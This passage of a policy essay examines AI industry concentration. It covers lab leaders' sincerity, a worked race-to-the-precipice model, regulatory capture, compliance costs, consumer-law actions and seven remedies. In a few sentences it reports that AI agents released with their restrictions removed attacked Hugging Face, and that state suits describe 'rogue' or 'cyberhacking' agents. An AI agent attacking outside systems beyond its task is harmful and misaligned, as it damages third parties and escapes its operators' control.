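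People can also deceive themselves. Someone who sincerely fears AI, and would also enjoy leading the most important company in history, has a strong incentive to conclude that leading it is the safest course. Each later compromise can seem necessary for the mission. Karpf compares this to effective altruism, a movement that set out to do as much good as possible with its money and later bought a castle. He thinks Amodei has a conscience, but he won't say the same of Altman or Musk.

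A person's friends may not point this out. *What just happened?*, an essay about the people who work on AI alignment, describes a community that was emotionally and strategically committed to almost never calling out bad uses of its own arguments. Until recently, it hardly criticised the AI companies. Many of its members had practical reasons to stay polite, because they worked at those companies or hoped to influence them.

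Selection has a similar effect even if nobody deceives themselves. Many people worried about superintelligence in 2013. Those who thought building it was indefensible did not start AI companies, and others, such as Coxon, joined one and left. The people still in charge are therefore those who found the arguments for building it convincing. They may be right, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are, because anyone who disagreed had a good reason to leave.

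In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Georgetown University computer scientist Cal Newport argues that sincerity is the problem, because people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. His example is the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI removed restrictions from a large number of agents and ran them in a poorly secured environment because it badly wanted progress on a hacking test. OpenAI also planned to sell shares, which gave it an ordinary reason to want a good score, but Newport says his sources have persuaded him that belief in superintelligence explains more of the irresponsible behaviour.

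Newport is also confident that these companies can't build superintelligence and that nobody knows how to. That claim looks less secure now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. His point about behaviour doesn't depend on this, because a company that wrongly believes it is about to build superintelligence could be as reckless as one that is right.

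This evidence about sincerity does not resolve the complaint about power. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes that complaint about an argument Alexander supports. In a different post, Alexander rejected the view that worried employees should quit and raise the alarm. He wanted to keep "plan C" open. Under this plan, the companies that care most about safety get as far ahead as they can, use their lead to make a very powerful AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

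Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compares this with a much cruder post by an American entrepreneur who openly wants to dominate everybody else. He finds the tone completely different, but writes that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, the good people must get powerful AI before the bad people do. Everyone in the race thinks they are the good people, so this reasoning works equally well for all of them. He suggests that in most conflicts, each side sincerely believes it must win. He has only medium confidence in his argument, and Alexander could reply that some developers really are more careful than others. But developers' own claims to be more careful don't help an outsider tell which ones are, because they all make the same claim.

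### Words and sacrifices

People who want to know a leader's motives usually look for sacrifices, because leaders can easily claim good motives whether or not they have them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. It multiplies the odds someone gave a claim beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

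Suppose an observer thinks a chief executive is equally likely to be sincere (mainly worried about the danger) or opportunistic (mainly interested in money or power). The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates about any real person.

| What the executive does | Chance if sincere | Chance if opportunistic | Ratio | New probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the public about AI | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
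| Holds back a profitable model and gains nothing by it | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| Holds back a profitable model and gets excellent publicity | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Doesn't hold the model back | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |

The odds that a founder is sincere rather than opportunistic start at 1 to 1. A warning raises them only to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, because an opportunist might well give the same warning. A costly delay raises them to 6 to 1, or 86%, because few opportunists would accept the loss. A delay is strong evidence of sincerity if opportunists would do it much less often than sincere people, even if most sincere people wouldn't do it either.

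If a delay is also good advertising, opportunists will copy it, and it will be no better than a speech as evidence of a company's motives. This is why people argue about whether Anthropic benefited from calling Claude Mythos too dangerous to release. OpenAI's delayed share offering is weak evidence for a similar reason, since the company was making heavy losses that could also explain the delay.

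The last row applies to David Sacks's dare. If an executive refuses to make a sacrifice, the probability that he or she is sincere falls only from 50% to 42%, because most sincere people in this example refuse too. Ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.5 would be nearly conclusive, but ten warnings from the same executive are not independent, because an opportunist who has given one will happily give nine more.

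Employees who resign provide some of the best evidence. Alexander notes that Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without signing a promise not to criticise it, although he thought this could cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares, but he didn't know that it would. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic and then wrote of the industry's fears, "This is not a marketing stunt", in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He added that executives and senior researchers often sound calmer in the press than in private. If he remembers their conversations correctly, the leaders have been playing down their fears.

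But even a great sacrifice shows only that someone believes what they say. The two categories in the example are also too simple, since most people have several motives at once. Sutskever and Brockman admitted this about themselves in their 2017 email to Musk and Altman.

### A model of the race

Sincere people in a race may still take risks that they would avoid if they were alone. In October 2013, the same month as Amodei's debate with Yudkowsky, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a mathematical model of this problem. Every team in the model wants to avoid a disaster, and nobody is greedy or dishonest.

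Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

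Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety level *s*.

1. If the trailing team accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the trailing team values that at 1 − *e*. It therefore expects *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To overtake, the trailing team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It would then win and expect almost *s* − *d*.
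3. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*). This simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.
4. The leader can therefore be as careful as *d*/*e* without provoking its rival. It has no wish to be less careful, since that would only increase its own chance of disaster.

Safety can't be more than 1, so the leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity. This matches the paper's formula.

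If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. The trailing team's expected payoff is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 if it accepts defeat. It would also get 0.05 by overtaking, so it gains nothing by cutting safety further. If the lead stays the same but the enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in both cases, so the lower risk comes entirely from the change in how the teams feel about each other.

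Enmity in this sense can come from fear, without malice. Sutskever and Brockman feared that Demis Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and Amodei was afraid of Altman controlling the most powerful AI. People who take the technology most seriously have the most reason to dread the wrong person winning, so sincere fear can make the race worse. The trailing team's enmity limits the leader's safety level, and the leader may not be able to change that enmity by being a good person.

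A leader who becomes slightly more careful can make matters worse. In the first example, if the leader raises its safety level from 0.25 to 0.3, the rival overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.1. Anthropic makes a similar argument for staying in the race. But if the leader takes every precaution and refuses to change course whatever its rival does, the rival needs to cut its safety level only to just under 0.8 to win, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to about 20%.

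Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, though it follows from their rules. The leading team still won't choose it, because that team values its rival's likely success at only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 from winning dangerously. Somebody who didn't care which team won would much prefer the safer outcome. With more than two teams, the benefit could disappear because the others would keep racing against one another.

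### How much the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The paper gives formulas for the chance of disaster in each condition, and these are the results when capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
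|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

A race is safest when no team knows where it stands, because teams cut fewer corners when they can't tell whether doing so would make the difference. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, but they rarely win. When every team's capability is public, even two very capable teams will take large risks if they are closely matched.

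Disaster is sometimes less likely when teams know everything than when each knows only its own capability. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when everything is public and 56% when each team knows only about itself. The frontier companies are probably closest to the public condition, because they can try each other's released models and compare test scores, but they know less about the models their rivals have not released.

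More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, build trust or agree on common aims. OpenAI's "merge and assist" promise was an attempt to do this.

### What the model leaves out

The percentages in these examples are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1 or say how much speed a company gains by giving up a unit of safety. The paper acknowledges several simplifications: every team feels the same enmity towards every other, information is either perfect or absent, and the teams choose once instead of reacting to events. The model also assumes that the teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are. In reality, people disagree widely about the danger, and the developer who worries least may cut the most corners without feeling any enmity.

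Because enmity is fixed in the model, a bigger lead may look better than it is. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25 has a safety level of 0.8. If it increased its lead to 0.3 but alarmed its rival so much that enmity rose to 0.6, its safety level would fall to 0.5. Plan C carries this risk, because a company that gets further ahead by treating everyone else as the bad guys gives them more reason to race.

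The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that developers will want at least some safety because an unsafe system may not work properly in the real world. Zuckerberg similarly argues that customers won't want unsafe agents, but both incentives offer little protection to people who aren't customers.

The same commenter suggested adding a government regulator. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, suppose the law requires both teams to have a safety level of at least 0.9. The leader can now take every precaution, because its rival would have to go below 0.8 to overtake, which the law forbids. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to zero, and the leader still wins. This works only if the regulator can measure safety and make both teams obey.

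The later paper *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) gives reasons for caution about such rules. It models an AI race over many rounds. When a team could win quickly, those that ignored safety tended to win at society's expense, which can justify regulation. But when winning took a long time, society did better under some conditions if developers took more risks, so imposing the same strict rules on every race could do harm.

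## How concentrated control changes the case for outside regulation

Adding a regulator can make the race safe in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but the model assumes a competent and neutral regulator, and real regulators may be neither. When a few very rich companies build frontier AI, the public has more to gain from good supervision, but the companies also have more means of influencing it in their favour. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

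### Accidents and promises

One argument for regulation concerns who pays when something goes wrong:

1. A company weighs the cost of a precaution against the losses that the company itself would suffer without it.
2. A serious AI accident would mostly hurt other people.
3. No court can make a company pay more than it has.

A company that cares about profit will take too few precautions against the largest accidents. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. Society would avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion and it saves money by taking the risk. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Concentration makes it worse, because a few models serve most of the customers and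 a single fault can reach all of them at once.

Many experts see a similar mismatch between those who cause the danger and those exposed to it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting them read one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. They gave AI developers and governments the most responsibility for dealing with the risks, but considered users and the public the most vulnerable. They also ranked competition between developers among the most severe risks, giving it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody changed course. That percentage is hard to interpret, because either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe.

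Zuckerberg would reply that lawsuits and lost customers already make companies careful. Concentration helps with medium-sized accidents, since a giant can pay a $10 billion judgment that would bankrupt a start-up. The threat of lawsuits stops working only when the damage exceeds what the company is worth, which is the kind of accident the leaders themselves say they fear.

Another argument starts from the companies' dependence on one another:

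1. The leading companies would all be safer if each of them took more precautions.
2. Each could get ahead by taking fewer than its rivals.
3. None of them can inspect a rival's laboratory or punish it for cheating.

Promises between rivals therefore need an outside enforcer. The record of voluntary commitments supports this. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause partly because of competition, and Mistral faced no penalty for ignoring the deadline it had accepted in Seoul.

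David Sacks thinks the companies can manage without an enforcer. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes his advice that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". Agreements are easier to keep among a few parties, which is why cartels tend to form in industries with few sellers. But cartel members can usually see one another's prices, while a company could train a forbidden model for months before any outsider noticed. American companies' promises would also not restrain DeepSeek or Alibaba. An American regulator would have much the same problem, so this argument supports an enforcer only within its jurisdiction.

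### Power over the public

Even if AI never caused an accident, its developers would still have a lot of power over other people. The argument from accountability has these premises:

1. People with power over the public should have to answer to it.
2. The leaders of a few companies decide what AI will do for hundreds of millions of users, and some of their decisions affect people who have never used it.
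3. The public can't vote these leaders out, and at most of the companies outside shareholders can't either.

Some public body should therefore be able to overrule the companies. Their effects reach people who aren't their customers. Marciniak writes that new housing has faced delays in parts of London where data centers compete for scarce electricity. He also points out that universities often lack the computing power to reproduce or challenge the companies' claims about frontier models. Some researchers rely on cloud credits from the industry they would be checking.

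Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, makes a similar argument, using social media as her example. According to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and said trying it again would be an enormous mistake. She wants Congress to legislate, as it did for railroads, medicines and nuclear power.

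Defenders of the companies can answer that customers have a quicker remedy than voters, since someone who dislikes Claude can cancel today, while someone who dislikes a regulator must wait for an election and may then lose it. That is true, but cancelling is not an option for people who aren't customers, such as a Londoner waiting for a flat. Accountability could also take forms other than safety regulation. A right to appeal account suspensions, or a public vote on a data center, might give ordinary people more influence than an agency that tests models for hacking ability.

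### Supervising five companies

Concentration may also make regulation more practical:

1. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centers full of scarce chips.
2. Few companies can afford them, and governments can find the buildings.
3. A regulator with limited staff can examine five developers much more thoroughly than 500.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects that governments would need to watch only the world's 5 to 10 largest companies. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, compares this favourably with nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. Governments could refuse advanced chips to any developer that rejected supervision, which would give a regulator a strong means of enforcement before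 a model existed.

Belfield acknowledges that the plan would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or if developers could spread training across many sites. A capability that needs a giant data center this year may need far less computing power in three years, when more people could build it. Politics can undermine the plan sooner, since Belfield was building on reporting rules in an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025.

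A regulator that finds it convenient to supervise five companies also has a reason to discourage a sixth.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of how that happens. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" rather than for the public's protection. An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices or obstacles to substitute products, and it particularly values control over who else may enter the market.

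The mechanism depends on how a rule spreads its costs and benefits. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $5 a year, and five companies share the $500 million. Each company gains $100 million a year, so it will pay for lobbyists. No household will spend more than $5 fighting back, and most will never hear of the rule. The companies can also organise more easily because there are only five of them, and each knows that the campaign may fail without it.

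Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938 to decide which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. He noted that the board had not allowed a single new trunk line (a major national airline) since its creation. The columnist Erick Erickson uses the same example in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), where he says the board approved none in 40 years. Fares in California showed the cost to passengers. Airlines that flew only within the state were outside the board's control, and one charged about half as much between Los Angeles and San Francisco as regulated airlines charged for similar distances.

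However, Congress passed a law in 1978 to end the board's control of routes and fares, and closed the board a few years later. Alfred Kahn, the board's chairman at the time, campaigned for the change. So capture can end, sometimes with help from inside the agency. Congress also kept a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, to regulate safety. The board's history is therefore a good argument against letting officials decide how many AI companies may exist, but a weaker one against letting them test models.

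Safety regulators can get too close to an industry as well. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 Max. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Google's preference for letting AI developers certify their own models has the same weakness.

Later scholars made the theory less sweeping. Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that officials also want votes, so consumers usually get something and the industry rarely gets everything it wants. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed how a company can profit from knowing more than the politicians who oversee its regulator. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that people allege capture far too easily. They asked accusers to show what the public interest required, how policy shifted from it towards the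 industry's interest, and that the industry intended the shift. They also described "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules that burden them, whereas the companies in Stigler's theory wanted strong rules that kept out competitors.

The argument from capture applies the theory to AI as follows:

1. The design of a safety rule could be worth billions of dollars to a few companies, while each member of the public has little reason to follow the details.
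2. The companies have the money, expertise and information that a regulator needs.
3. Officials and outside experts may depend on the companies, or on their investors, for their next job or grant.

The rule will then tend to serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. Erickson thinks this is already happening. He writes that nonprofits that would advise a new AI agency get money from donors who have also invested in Anthropic. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) adds a commercial motive, arguing that Anthropic needs its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

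Joe Lonsdale of Palantir says the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic, so he would presumably profit from such an oligopoly. But he also helped fund Leading the Future's campaign against state AI laws.

These critics provide evidence of a motive, which is only part of what Carpenter and Moss asked for. Anthropic's leaked draft bill is better evidence of capture, because it was weaker than the company's public proposals. But this would be corrosive capture, in which companies weaken regulation, rather than an attempt to keep out start-ups, since making audits easier to pass is a poor way to do that.

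*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), the main study of capture in AI policy, also found more concern about weak rules than about strict ones. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed the wrong goals. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academics. Seventeen interviews can't establish how often these tactics succeed, but the companies' campaigns against SB 1047 and for preemption fit the experts' description better than Stigler's.

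The argument from capture therefore can't settle whether to regulate. Companies powerful enough to control a regulator are probably also powerful enough to prevent one, and some would prefer to. The argument is more useful for deciding how to design a regulator. A regulator is harder to capture if it can pay competitive salaries, hire evaluators with public money, run its own tests and publish its reasons.

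### Who can afford the rules

Concentration can grow even under an honest regulator, because of simple arithmetic:

1. Some compliance costs, such as an annual audit, are similar for every developer.
2. A large company spreads them over much more revenue.
3. Small competitors therefore pay more for each dollar they earn, and some will never enter the market.

The following illustrative example gives the cost of complying with a safety law as a share of revenue, assuming this is $10 million a year whatever a company's size.

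| Annual revenue | If every developer pays | If only developers above $1 billion pay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 0% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without a threshold, the company with $500 million in revenue pays a share of its revenue 100 times as large as the giant does. A $1 billion threshold would exempt that company, so only the giant would pay and the law would slightly favour its smaller rivals.

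A threshold can discourage companies just below it from growing. A developer with a 10% profit margin earns $100 million on $1 billion of revenue. If it grows slightly and has to pay the $10 million, its profit falls to about $90 million, and it must reach $1.1 billion in revenue to earn $100 million again. Phasing in the duties as a company grows would remove most of that incentive to stay small.

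Revenue is also an imperfect guide to danger. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell, so a revenue threshold would have exempted it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly avoided this problem by counting spending on AI as well as revenue. A developer that only just met the Act's spending test of $1 billion over three years would average $333 million a year, and the $10 million would be 3% of that.

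An approval process based on model size would normally exempt start-ups until they build very large models. Erickson objects that Anthropic would clear such a process and start-ups would not. Belfield argues that any organisation able to train a frontier model can afford the paperwork, because compliance would be a small part of the cost of development. The price of chips keeps out far more competitors than an audit would. OpenAI's planned spending on computing supports this view, since a compliance bill of $10 million would be 0.02% of the $50 billion it committed for 2026.

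Delay could hurt a newcomer more than any fee. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has one product would lose $60 million while waiting three months for approval. Google could keep selling its older models while it waited. A firm deadline for the regulator's decision would help that start-up more than a cheaper audit.

### Government power and open models

People who distrust governments have a different worry about putting a regulator in charge of a concentrated industry:

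1. An agency that can block a model has a hold over its developer.
2. Officials can use that hold for purposes unrelated to safety, such as punishing a critic or demanding a surveillance tool.
3. When there are only a few developers, the government can gain power over the whole technology by putting pressure on those few.

Pete Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic makes this fear reasonable. But Hegseth used procurement laws that already existed, so refusing to create an AI regulator would not have stopped him. A new law could even protect developers by limiting officials to published tests, requiring them to explain their decisions, and letting courts review those decisions. This argument is stronger against some kinds of regulator, such as a single official with wide discretion, than against regulation in general.

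Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a constitutional approach to the same problem, with checks and balances among the public, the state, companies and powerful AI systems. They count these AI systems as a fourth centre of power, but not as persons. This approach would avoid having to trust either Amodei or the president completely. It would be harder to set up than a single agency, and companies could exploit disagreements among the bodies that supervise them.

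The last argument for caution concerns open models:

1. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and change an open model without asking its developer.
2. The developer can't monitor or recall the copies.
3. A law that made developers control every later use of a model would therefore make open release impossible.

Everyone would then depend on the companies that sell access to closed models. Erickson thinks Meta has the most to lose, but Meta's newest models are closed, so the burden would now fall more heavily on developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. Open release spreads the use of AI more widely than control over its development, because a person who downloads a model still can't train the next one.

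One objection to open models is that criminals can download them too, remove their safeguards and keep them forever. Erickson says open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, governments and companies have about that long to prepare for a dangerous ability before anyone can download a model that has it. Regulators could test open models before release and block only those above a danger threshold, as Hassabis proposed. That would leave most open models alone but prevent the most powerful ones from dispersing power.

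### Consumer law against AI companies

American officials have meanwhile begun to use existing laws. On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. The inquiry had been under way for months, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

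On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The company began pitching its shares to investors the same day (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This ban could make some safety commitments enforceable. A company that tells customers it tests every model for dangerous abilities, and then skips the tests, may have deceived them. But the FTC usually can't fine a company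 for a first violation, and a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Khan doubts that the inquiry will achieve much. She told ABC News to take reports of it "with a huge grain of salt", because the agency's chair has said that only Trump decides what it does. She may be right, because if the president can direct the inquiry, he can drop it to help a friend or extend it to hurt an enemy. Anthropic had spent much of the year in conflict with his administration, though no public evidence connects the inquiry to that conflict.

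States can also enforce the law against AI companies. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report by Platformer, all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. They sued while a Republican president was resisting new rules for the industry.

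The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win people's trust, and that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped some plan suicide or violence. They also say that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the suits also cover the company's rogue agents, and that Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". No court has ruled on the allegations. All the incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

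OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young people and wants policies that apply to the entire industry, "not just one company". The objection has some merit, because a settlement would bind only OpenAI, but such suits can still be powerful. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state over harm to teenagers, and it promised stronger protections for children. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

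Consumer law works best when the victim is a customer and the harm has already happened. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer when the agents attacked it. The states are trying to bring such attacks within consumer law by arguing that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. Even if that argument succeeds, their courts will judge OpenAI after the attack has happened.

### Seven remedies

Some remedies make AI safer without dispersing power, while others disperse power but may speed up the AI race. The table compares the likely effects of the main remedies.

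| Remedy | Effect on safety | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Can stop a dangerous product before it does harm, but misses models used only inside a company | Delays favour large companies, and the state gains a veto |
| Independent audits | Can reveal dangerous practices, but prevent harm only if someone acts on the findings | Fixed costs favour large companies unless the law exempts small ones |
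| Liability | Rewards precautions, except against disasters larger than the company | Costs rise with the harm, though large companies can better afford lawyers |
| Consumer protection | Punishes false claims and harm to customers, mostly afterwards | Little direct effect |
| Antitrust | Little direct benefit, and more competitors could intensify the race | Can reduce market power directly |
| Open release | Lets outsiders study a model, but nobody can recall it | Disperses use more than development |
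| Public or international project | Could remove commercial pressure, if its managers are competent | Replaces several private powers with one public power |

Approval before release is the only one of these that lets an outsider block a model before the public can use it. Its critics compare it to drug regulation. After Congress tightened the rules for new medicines in 1962, opponents complained of a "drug lag" that kept useful treatments from patients, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount. Approval could delay AI in a similar way, and the people who lost most might never find out what they had missed. Approval also doesn't cover automated research inside a laboratory, which worries Amodei most. Belfield would therefore start earlier, with a risk assessment before a large training run, and might eventually require permission to begin it.

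Sacks rejects an approval system and prefers to rely on product liability and market pressure. Erickson also likes liability, because its cost depends on what a product does. A harmless start-up pays little for liability, while an audit costs it nearly as much as it costs Anthropic. Constantin points out that Europe has also strengthened liability. From 9 December 2026, its product rules treat software as a product under strict liability, so victims must prove that the software was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use them. Europe's AI Act also puts duties on developers in advance, so Europe uses liability alongside regulation, while Sacks wants liability as a substitute for it.

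The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, sees concentration as the central problem. Its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power* warned that audits could entrench the industry's power and distract from stronger measures. The report called for stronger antitrust enforcement and for companies to have to demonstrate that they were not doing harm, so that the public wouldn't have to discover and prove each harm. AI Now and Sacks both suspect that the companies will turn safety rules to their own advantage, but Sacks wants fewer rules made in advance, while AI Now wants rules that are harder for them to bend.

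In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar went further and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

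The bill addresses the fear of a race, because nobody could win by breaking a promise that the law enforced with prison. It could also reduce concentration for a while, since competitors could catch up with leaders who weren't allowed to advance. But it would bind only those within reach of American law. It would also give the department great power over a handful of companies, so capture and political abuse would matter more than under a weaker law. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". AI already exceeds people at some kinds of mathematics, so officials and judges would have to decide how general that ability must be.

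A public project would go further in changing who controls the technology. Belfield suggests a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. It would start with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. He thinks it could be more legitimate and secure than leaving the work to big technology companies or one country. If it succeeded, its members would no longer race each other commercially. But control would be more concentrated than now, and anyone who captured the project would have no domestic rival to stop them. China might also see an American-led project as a reason to race harder.

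Antitrust enforcement would move in the other direction, but it could reduce the big cloud companies' power without creating more frontier developers. Regulators could stop these companies from buying AI developers, or from using their control of computing power to favour their own models. Marciniak considers competition policy necessary but insufficient, because people who depend on a service still need ways to challenge its decisions and to switch providers.

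Timing matters especially for this remedy. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a collapse like those in the railroad industry could let the dominant firms absorb their weaker rivals unless regulators act first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to pay enormous sums for computing power, and either could become a weaker rival if its revenue stopped growing. Google and Microsoft have other businesses to support them. A regulator that waited for a crash might have to let Google or Microsoft take over a failing developer to keep its models running and its weights secure.
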